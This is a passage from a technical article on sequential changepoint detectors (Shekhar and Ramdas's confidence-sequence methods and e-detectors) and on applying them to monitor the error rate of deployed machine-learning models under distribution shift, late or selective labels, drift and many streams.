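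Most of this gap comes from the proof. Dropping the unnecessary factor of 3 reduces the bound to about 625. The proof also requires the full width of the interval to be less than the shift, to allow for a sample mean at the edge of its margin of error. In a typical run the sample mean is close to θ₁, and the interval excludes θ₀ once half its width is below 0.4, after about 152 observations. The remaining factor of two arises partly because the interval must stay valid at all times. The comparison may also somewhat understate the detector's performance, because its actual ARL may be well above the guaranteed 500.

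Nor is 78 a strict minimum at this ARL, because it is only the leading term as α goes to zero.

The theory is more reliable on how the delay scales. For normal data with enough history, Shekhar and Ramdas show that the mean delay is at most of order

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha) + \log\log(1/\Delta)}{\Delta^2},$$

which matches the best possible rate up to the slowly growing log log term. Halving the shift to 0.2 raises u from 624 to about 2,540. A user who wants to forecast the delay for a particular stream should simulate it.

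### The 2023 simulations

In their main test, Shekhar and Ramdas generated normal data whose mean rose from 0 to 0.4 after 800 observations, and repeated the experiment 250 times. In the one trial they show in detail, the alarm came at observation 1,264, a delay of 464. They do not state α for this experiment, but at α = 0.001 the half-width calculation for an unknown starting mean gives a delay of about 500, which is close to the delay in that trial and about a hundredth of the formal bound.

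A second test used observations between 0 and 1 whose mean rose from 0.4 to 0.6 after 800 observations, with α = 0.01. In the trial shown, the alarm came at observation 863, 63 observations after the change. Detection was faster partly because the shift was larger relative to the noise, at about 0.7 standard deviations of the new data. The intervals in this test also adapt to the variance of the data.

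For several kinds of change, including changes in means and distribution functions, the average delay over 250 trials was roughly proportional to 1/Δ², as the theory predicts.

Shekhar and Ramdas also compared their detector with kernel CUSUM, a nonparametric version of CUSUM that Flynn and Yoo proposed in 2019. The task was to detect when two streams that had followed the same distribution began to differ. Both methods measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions computed using a kernel, which measures the similarity between pairs of observations. The data came from three public classification datasets.

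| Dataset | Delay, backward detector | Delay, kernel CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs | 251 | 441 |
| Banknote | 38 | 62 |
| Occupancy | 23 | 59 |

For this comparison, they calibrated both methods on past normal data to an ARL of at least 500. The results are good evidence that the statistic separates old from new data well, but they don't show how the detector performs at its guaranteed threshold.

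### Computing cost

The forward-only detector usually does a fixed amount of work per observation. The backward detector reprocesses the whole history at each new observation, so even for a simple mean its total computation grows with the square of the stream's length. In the kernel case, computing one backward sequence already takes time quadratic in the number of observations, so the total time is cubic, or roughly 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations for a stream of 10,000 observations.

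Shekhar and Ramdas suggest using kernel statistics that are faster to compute, or building a backward sequence less often. Checking less often cannot make a false alarm happen earlier, so the ARL guarantee still holds, but a real change may go undetected until the next check.

### The 2024 successor: many forward sequences

The detector that Shekhar and Ramdas presented in 2024 uses only forward confidence sequences. At each observation, the user starts a new sequence, updates all the earlier ones, and raises an alarm if the current sets have no point in common. After a change, the sequences that started before it still carry information about θ₀, while those that started after it use only data from after the change. A user who can state a normal range adds it to the intersection as another set. If that range is a single value, the method is equivalent to Lorden's scheme of starting a new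 test at every observation.

This design raises the guaranteed ARL to 1/α. Suppose nothing has changed, and let S be the first time any of the sequences excludes θ₀. No alarm can come before S, because until then the sequences all contain θ₀. Each sequence acts as a test that rejects when it excludes θ₀, so S is the alarm time of Lorden's method. The e-detector argument for that method gives $\mathbb{E}_\infty[S] \ge 1/\alpha$.

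The argument requires each new sequence to have an error probability of at most α given all the data before it starts. The published proof bounds only the overall error probability, which is not enough. The usual constructions from betting games do satisfy the stronger condition. The argument does not apply to backward sequences because they reuse old data, and Shekhar and Ramdas report that they could not extend the improved bound to them.

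The normal data can now be dependent. A betting game for a mean remains fair if each observation has expected value θ₀ given the earlier ones, even when the variance or shape of its distribution depends on them. The same game is generally not fair when played in reverse order, so the backward detector needs independent data.

The delay bound is still 3u/(1 − α). In the proof, the forward sequence that starts at the beginning of each block replaces the backward set. The data before the change may be dependent, but those after it must be independent of each other and of the earlier data.

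For observations between 0 and 1, the 2024 paper gives a sharper bound, of order log(1/(αK))/K, where K is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new distribution to any distribution whose mean is within Δ/2 of θ₀. The Δ/2 allowance covers uncertainty about the starting mean, and for small shifts it can reduce K to about a quarter of its value for a known mean. The stated condition for this bound also requires a long history before the change, about 22,900 observations for a shift of 0.2 at α = 0.001. The non-partitioned e-detector of Saha and Ramdas removes the Δ/2 allowance from the leading term when the change comes late enough.

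### Experiments with the 2024 detector

The conference version adds experiments that the 2023 preprint lacks. They use beta-distributed observations between 0 and 1 and simple intervals that are quick to compute. On independent data, with α = 0.001 and 50 trials for each shift between 0.05 and 0.175, the new detector and the backward detector had similar delays, and neither was consistently faster. At a shift of 0.05, both average delays reached the cap of 24,000 observations, so the true delays were longer.

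Both detectors also met their ARL targets in a separate test, but this is weak evidence about the methods as published. The original intervals were so conservative that Shekhar and Ramdas shrank them for this test, which removes the theoretical guarantee. They also stopped every run at 50,000 observations, so the test could not confirm the target of 100,000 at the smallest α.

When given the exact distributions before and after the change, CUSUM detected a shift of 0.1 much faster than the new detector did. In another experiment, each observation's distribution depended on whether the previous observation was below 0.5, while its mean stayed fixed until the change. The new detector detected the change in this setting, where the backward detector does not apply. The delay theorem does not cover this case either, because the data remained dependent after the change.

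The total computation is again at least quadratic in the number of observations, since each new one requires updating all the earlier sequences. Shekhar and Ramdas suggest keeping only a window of the most recent sequences. The window must be long enough to include a sequence that started before the change, because otherwise there is nothing to compare the new data with. Keeping the intersection of the discarded sets would preserve that comparison with little extra computation.

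Other researchers have since applied the detector to bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. *Catoni-Style Change Point Detection for Regret Minimization in Non-Stationary Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2025) uses it to detect changes in an option's average reward, even if the rewards are prone to extreme values.

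## Using the detectors to monitor a deployed model

A deployed machine-learning model can supply the kind of stream these detectors need. Each time the correct answer for a case, called its label, becomes known, the user records the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was. The simplest loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, so its expected value is the error rate. Much of the difficulty in monitoring comes from obtaining the labels.

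### Watching the inputs or watching the loss

Inputs can be monitored without labels, but a change in them is an unreliable sign that a model's predictions have become worse. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from patients' records. If a hospital starts to admit more young adults, the inputs change, but the predictions may well improve because sepsis risk is easier to predict in the young. If a new microbe is especially severe in children, the inputs could look the same while the predictions become worse.

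Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore monitor the expected loss. They call a shift harmful if it raises the expected loss by more than a tolerance ε that the user chooses, and benign otherwise. The loss must be bounded. Their method has three steps:

1. Before deployment, use held-out labelled cases to compute an upper confidence bound U on the normal expected loss. It is wrong with probability at most δ₁.
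2. After each new label, compute a lower bound $L_t$ on the average expected loss since deployment. The bounds come from a confidence sequence, so the probability that any of them is ever wrong is at most δ₂.
3. Raise an alarm when $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

If the average expected loss never exceeds its normal value by more than ε, a false alarm can happen only if one of the bounds is wrong, so the probability of ever raising one is at most δ₁ + δ₂. The observations must be independent, but their distribution may keep changing.

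Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and then fed it corrupted ones, with a tolerance of 10%. Across 50 runs per corruption, only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest corruption to a person. A second experiment used photographs with three levels of fog and a model that outputs a set of candidate labels. Only the heaviest fog was consistently harmful.

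The method's main weakness is that it averages the error over all labels since deployment. Suppose the error rate rises from 0.10 to 0.20 after 10,000 labels, and the tolerated increase is 0.05. The average passes 0.15 only after another 10,000 labels, so even a user who knew it exactly would have to wait that long. To avoid this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest Lorden's scheme of starting a new test at every observation, which gives an ARL guarantee instead of a bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

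Conformal test martingales, a rival approach, compare each new labelled case with earlier ones and accumulate evidence against the hypothesis that the data have not changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a sudden shift that reduced accuracy by more than 10%, and most of the 50 conformal runs missed it. The conformal tests also responded similarly to a benign slow drift and a harmful one. But Prinster and colleagues argue that methods that track the loss tend to detect harmful shifts more slowly than conformal tests. Both claims may be right, because the simulated sudden shift came after at most 100 normal cases, and a conformal test that starts with a large labelled sample has many more cases to compare new ones with.

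WATCH addresses false alarms from benign shifts by giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble current inputs, so a moderate change in the mix of patients need not trigger an alarm. The false-alarm guarantee depends on these weights being correct and on a further assumption that early versions of the paper omitted.

### A simulated classifier

Shekhar and Ramdas applied their backward detector to the harmful-shift problem in a simulation. Each case has two features and belongs to one of two equally common classes. The features are normally distributed around (−1, 0) for one class and (1, 0) for the other, with variance one in each direction. The classifier uses only the sign of the first feature, which is the best possible rule for these data and has an error rate of about 0.16.

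The change rotates the two class means around the origin while the classifier stays the same. A rotation by γ moves the means to ±cos γ on the first feature, and the error rate becomes the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −cos γ. In the main test, the error rate rose by about 0.16 after 800 cases, which corresponds to a rotation of about 62 degrees. A rotation of 45 degrees would raise the error rate by only about 0.08.

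Because only a rise matters, the detector compares an upper bound from the forward sequence with lower bounds from the backward sequences. It has no tolerance, so it treats any rise as harmful. The average delay was again roughly inversely proportional to the square of the rise. The simulation's conditions were favorable, with independent cases, immediate labels and a single abrupt change, so the results are not evidence of how the detector would perform in a real deployment.

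### Choosing a detector

An e-detector suits a loss with a stated limit, such as a contract that allows at most 10% errors. Confidence sequences suit quantities that should stay stable but have no obvious limit, such as the average length of a chatbot's answers. Many users have no contractual limit but do have held-out cases from before deployment. They can use the bound U plus a tolerance as the limit for an e-detector.

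### Choosing the false-alarm setting

The ARL is measured in observations, so the user should convert it into days. At 200 labelled cases a day, an ARL of 1,000 allows a false alarm every five days on average, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. An ARL of 100,000 corresponds to 500 days and adds little delay. For an e-SR detector with a ceiling of 0.10, tuned to an error rate of 0.20, the bound on the mean delay after a rise to that rate increases from about 210 labels to about 314, a difference of about half a day.

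A user who wants to limit the chance of a false alarm over a fixed period instead can choose α using the bound αn from the first section. Ninety days contain 18,000 labels, so a 5% limit requires α = 0.05/18,000, which corresponds to an ARL of 360,000.

An e-detector can also bound the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Shin and colleagues point out that the user only has to give the e-processes starting weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ that add up to at most one. The e-SR recursion becomes

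$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1} + w_n).$$

The gambler now divides a single dollar among all the starting times instead of receiving a new dollar before each observation. If the data are normal, the expected total at any stopping time is at most one, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

Late changes then take longer to detect, as with the shrinking shares of α in the first section. With weights $w_j = 6/(\pi^2 j^2)$, the e-process that starts right after the changepoint must grow by a factor of $1/(\alpha w_{\nu+1})$ to raise the alarm on its own. The logarithm of this factor is about log(1/α) + 2 log ν + 0.5, so each doubling of ν adds about 31 labels to the delay bound in the error-rate example.

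| False-alarm standard | Delay bound (labels) | Days at 200 labels a day |
|---|---|---|
| ARL of at least 1,000 | 210 | 1.0 |
| ARL of at least 100,000 | 314 | 1.6 |
| At most 5% in the first 90 days | 342 | 1.7 |
| At most 5% ever, change after one year | 637 | 3.2 |

For a change this large, detection under even the strictest standard takes only about two days longer than with an ARL of 1,000. The extra delay is longer when the change is small or labels are scarce. At 200 labels a month instead of 200 a day, it would be about two months.

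### A ceiling that is wrong

All these figures assume that the ceiling is correct. A common mistake is to set it from the training data, on which a model usually makes fewer errors than on new cases. A small held-out sample can also underestimate the error rate by chance. If the ceiling is too low, alarms start soon after launch and resume after every restart, even though the error rate stays level.

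Raising the ARL target, 1/α, is a poor way to reduce false alarms when the ceiling is below the true normal rate. If the true normal rate is 0.12 and the ceiling is 0.10, the time between false alarms grows roughly with the square root of 1/α, so raising the target a hundredfold makes false alarms only about ten times rarer.

The better solution is the held-out upper bound of Podkopaev and Ramdas. In their simulations, 1,000 held-out cases put the bound about 0.025 above the estimated loss. They used bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses, which were much tighter than the standard Hoeffding bound. A higher bound can make the detector miss a modest real deterioration, but a larger held-out sample reduces the margin. When an e-detector uses such a bound, its ARL guarantee holds only if the bound is correct, because every e-process relies on the same held-out sample.

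Normal variation over the day or week can cause similar trouble. Suppose the error rate is 0.08 on weekdays and 0.14 at weekends. The weekly average is about 0.097, but the e-detector's guarantee requires the rate to be at most 0.10 at every step, which fails each weekend. Alarms that cluster on the same days or at the same hours are a sign of this problem.

The user could raise the ceiling to 0.14 throughout, but this would slow detection on weekdays. Setting separate ceilings for weekdays and weekends is usually better. This is valid because Shin and colleagues only require an increment to have an average of at most one given the past, and the calendar is known in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a running average, which also allows for such cycles if it stays below the ceiling throughout. But if the user starts a new test at every observation, the tests that start on a Saturday have the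 weekend problem again.

### Late, missing and selectively collected labels

Late labels delay every alarm by at least the time they take to arrive. Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee still holds when labels arrive late and in batches, but the order of arrival can cause a bias. For example, a lender may discover a mistaken approval within months, when the borrower defaults, but can confirm a correct one only at the end of the loan's term. The error rate among the first labels is then too high. To avoid this, the user can wait until all the labels for a given week's predictions have arrived and process them together.

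If no labels are available, a second model can estimate where the first one is likely to be wrong. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train such an error estimator on labelled data from before deployment. They choose the threshold that best separates high-error cases from the rest, and monitor the share of new cases whose estimated error is above it. The estimator only has to rank most cases correctly, not predict the size of each error accurately.

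They tested the detector on US census data, with models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained each model on one state's data from 2014 and applied it to the other states and to later years. The detector found 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averages the predicted errors found only 1% of the harmful shifts.

The method's false-alarm guarantee assumes that low-error cases wrongly placed above the threshold do not become more common after deployment. Nobody can check this without labels. The method also cannot detect a change that does not affect the inputs, such as the new microbe in the sepsis example.

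A small number of labels removes the need for this assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model label the remaining cases and use the true labels to correct its bias. In its simplest form, their estimate of the loss is

$$\text{loss by model labels, unlabelled cases} + \big(\text{true loss} - \text{loss by model labels}\big)\text{ on labelled cases}.$$

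For example, suppose the labelling model estimates an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases it estimates 10%, but the true rate is 16%. The corrected estimate is 12 + (16 − 10) = 18%. This estimate is unbiased even if the labelling model is poor, but it varies less when the model is good. Zhang and colleagues use the estimate in the Podkopaev–Ramdas test and preserve the test's false-alarm guarantee.

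One of their experiments monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, as it answered questions from several public benchmarks. Each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases, and harder questions began at step 200. The average loss passed the permitted level at step 280. With a weak labelling model, the new method raised its alarm at around step 500, compared with step 530 using true labels alone. With GPT-4.1, a stronger labelling model, the average alarm time fell to about step 450.

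The correction works only if the labelled cases are a random sample of all cases. If staff label only the cases that customers complain about, the measured error rate will be far too high, and it will change whenever the complaints process does. An alarm that coincides with a change in how people collect labels is therefore suspect.

The user can correct for selection if they know each case's probability of being labelled. Suppose staff label every complaint and a random 10% of the other cases. An error among the complaints then counts once, an error among the other labelled cases counts ten times, and every unlabelled case counts as zero. The expected value of this weighted loss is the true error rate. An e-detector with increments $1 + \lambda(X/m - 1)$, where m is the ceiling and λ lies between 0 and 1, can use the weighted loss as X, because it only requires X to be nonnegative with a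 mean of at most m. The weighted losses vary more, so detection takes longer. If the labelling probabilities are unknown, the user can't make this correction, and the only safe course is to label a fresh random sample.

### Slow drift and many streams

Slow drift is most dangerous when the user keeps resetting the baseline. If the error rate rises by 0.01 a month and the user resets the baseline each month, a detector with a tolerance of 0.05 never raises an alarm, even though the rate is 0.12 higher after a year. Conformal tests can have a similar problem, because the evidence may start to shrink once shifted data make up much of the history. A long-term plot comparing the loss with its level at launch reveals the drift.

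The user should therefore keep the original ceiling until someone approves a new one. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the share of one class started at 25% and rose ten percentage points every 200 cases until it reached 85%. Their test, which used a fixed baseline, consistently detected the harmful rise in average loss. Using a mixture of tunings also helps an e-detector.

Large organizations often monitor many streams at once, such as one for each customer group or region. If 100 e-detectors each have an ARL target of 1,000 and every stream gets one label per step, the mean time to the first false alarm in any stream is only guaranteed to be at least ten steps. A common sign of this problem is a steady series of alarms from different streams, with few recurring in the same stream.

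Shin and colleagues' result that an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector solves this problem. If the user raises each stream's threshold from 1,000 to 100,000, any alarm implies that the average of the 100 statistics is at least 1,000. The ARL for the whole collection is then at least 1,000 again, even if the streams depend on one another, provided each stream's ceiling holds given the past of all of them. For a change in a single stream, the extra delay is the same as with an ARL target of 100,000. If a change is likely to affect many streams together, the user can instead raise the alarm when the average reaches 1,000, which happens no later than the first time a single stream reaches 100,000.

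### After an alarm

An alarm shows only that something has probably changed. Before retraining the model, the user needs to know roughly when, because that determines which labelled cases represent the new conditions. Shekhar and Ramdas estimate the changepoint as the time at which the forward and backward confidence sets are farthest apart. The estimates were usually close to the true changepoint in their simulations, but Shekhar and Ramdas do not prove any guarantee. In 2025 Saha and Ramdas proposed confidence sets for the changepoint, which give a range of plausible times instead of a single estimate.

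Shekhar and Ramdas also estimate the size of the change as the largest distance between a point in one of these two sets and a point in the other. This estimate includes the margins of error of both sets, so it is likely to be too large. The raw error rate just before the alarm tends to be too high as well, because an unlucky run of errors makes an alarm more likely. Labels that arrive after the alarm give a fairer measure of the new loss.

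What to do next depends on the cause of the change. WATCH helps find the cause by running a second test on the inputs alone. In simulated examples by Prinster and colleagues, an alarm without a detected input change pointed to a new relationship between inputs and labels, as with the new microbe. The user then needs new labels to retrain the model, because reweighting the old ones cannot correct for the new relationship. When the second test also detected an input change, the alarm pointed to cases too far from the earlier data for reweighting to help, such as a much older group of patients. The hospital could then stop using the model for those patients until it has collected enough labelled cases from them.
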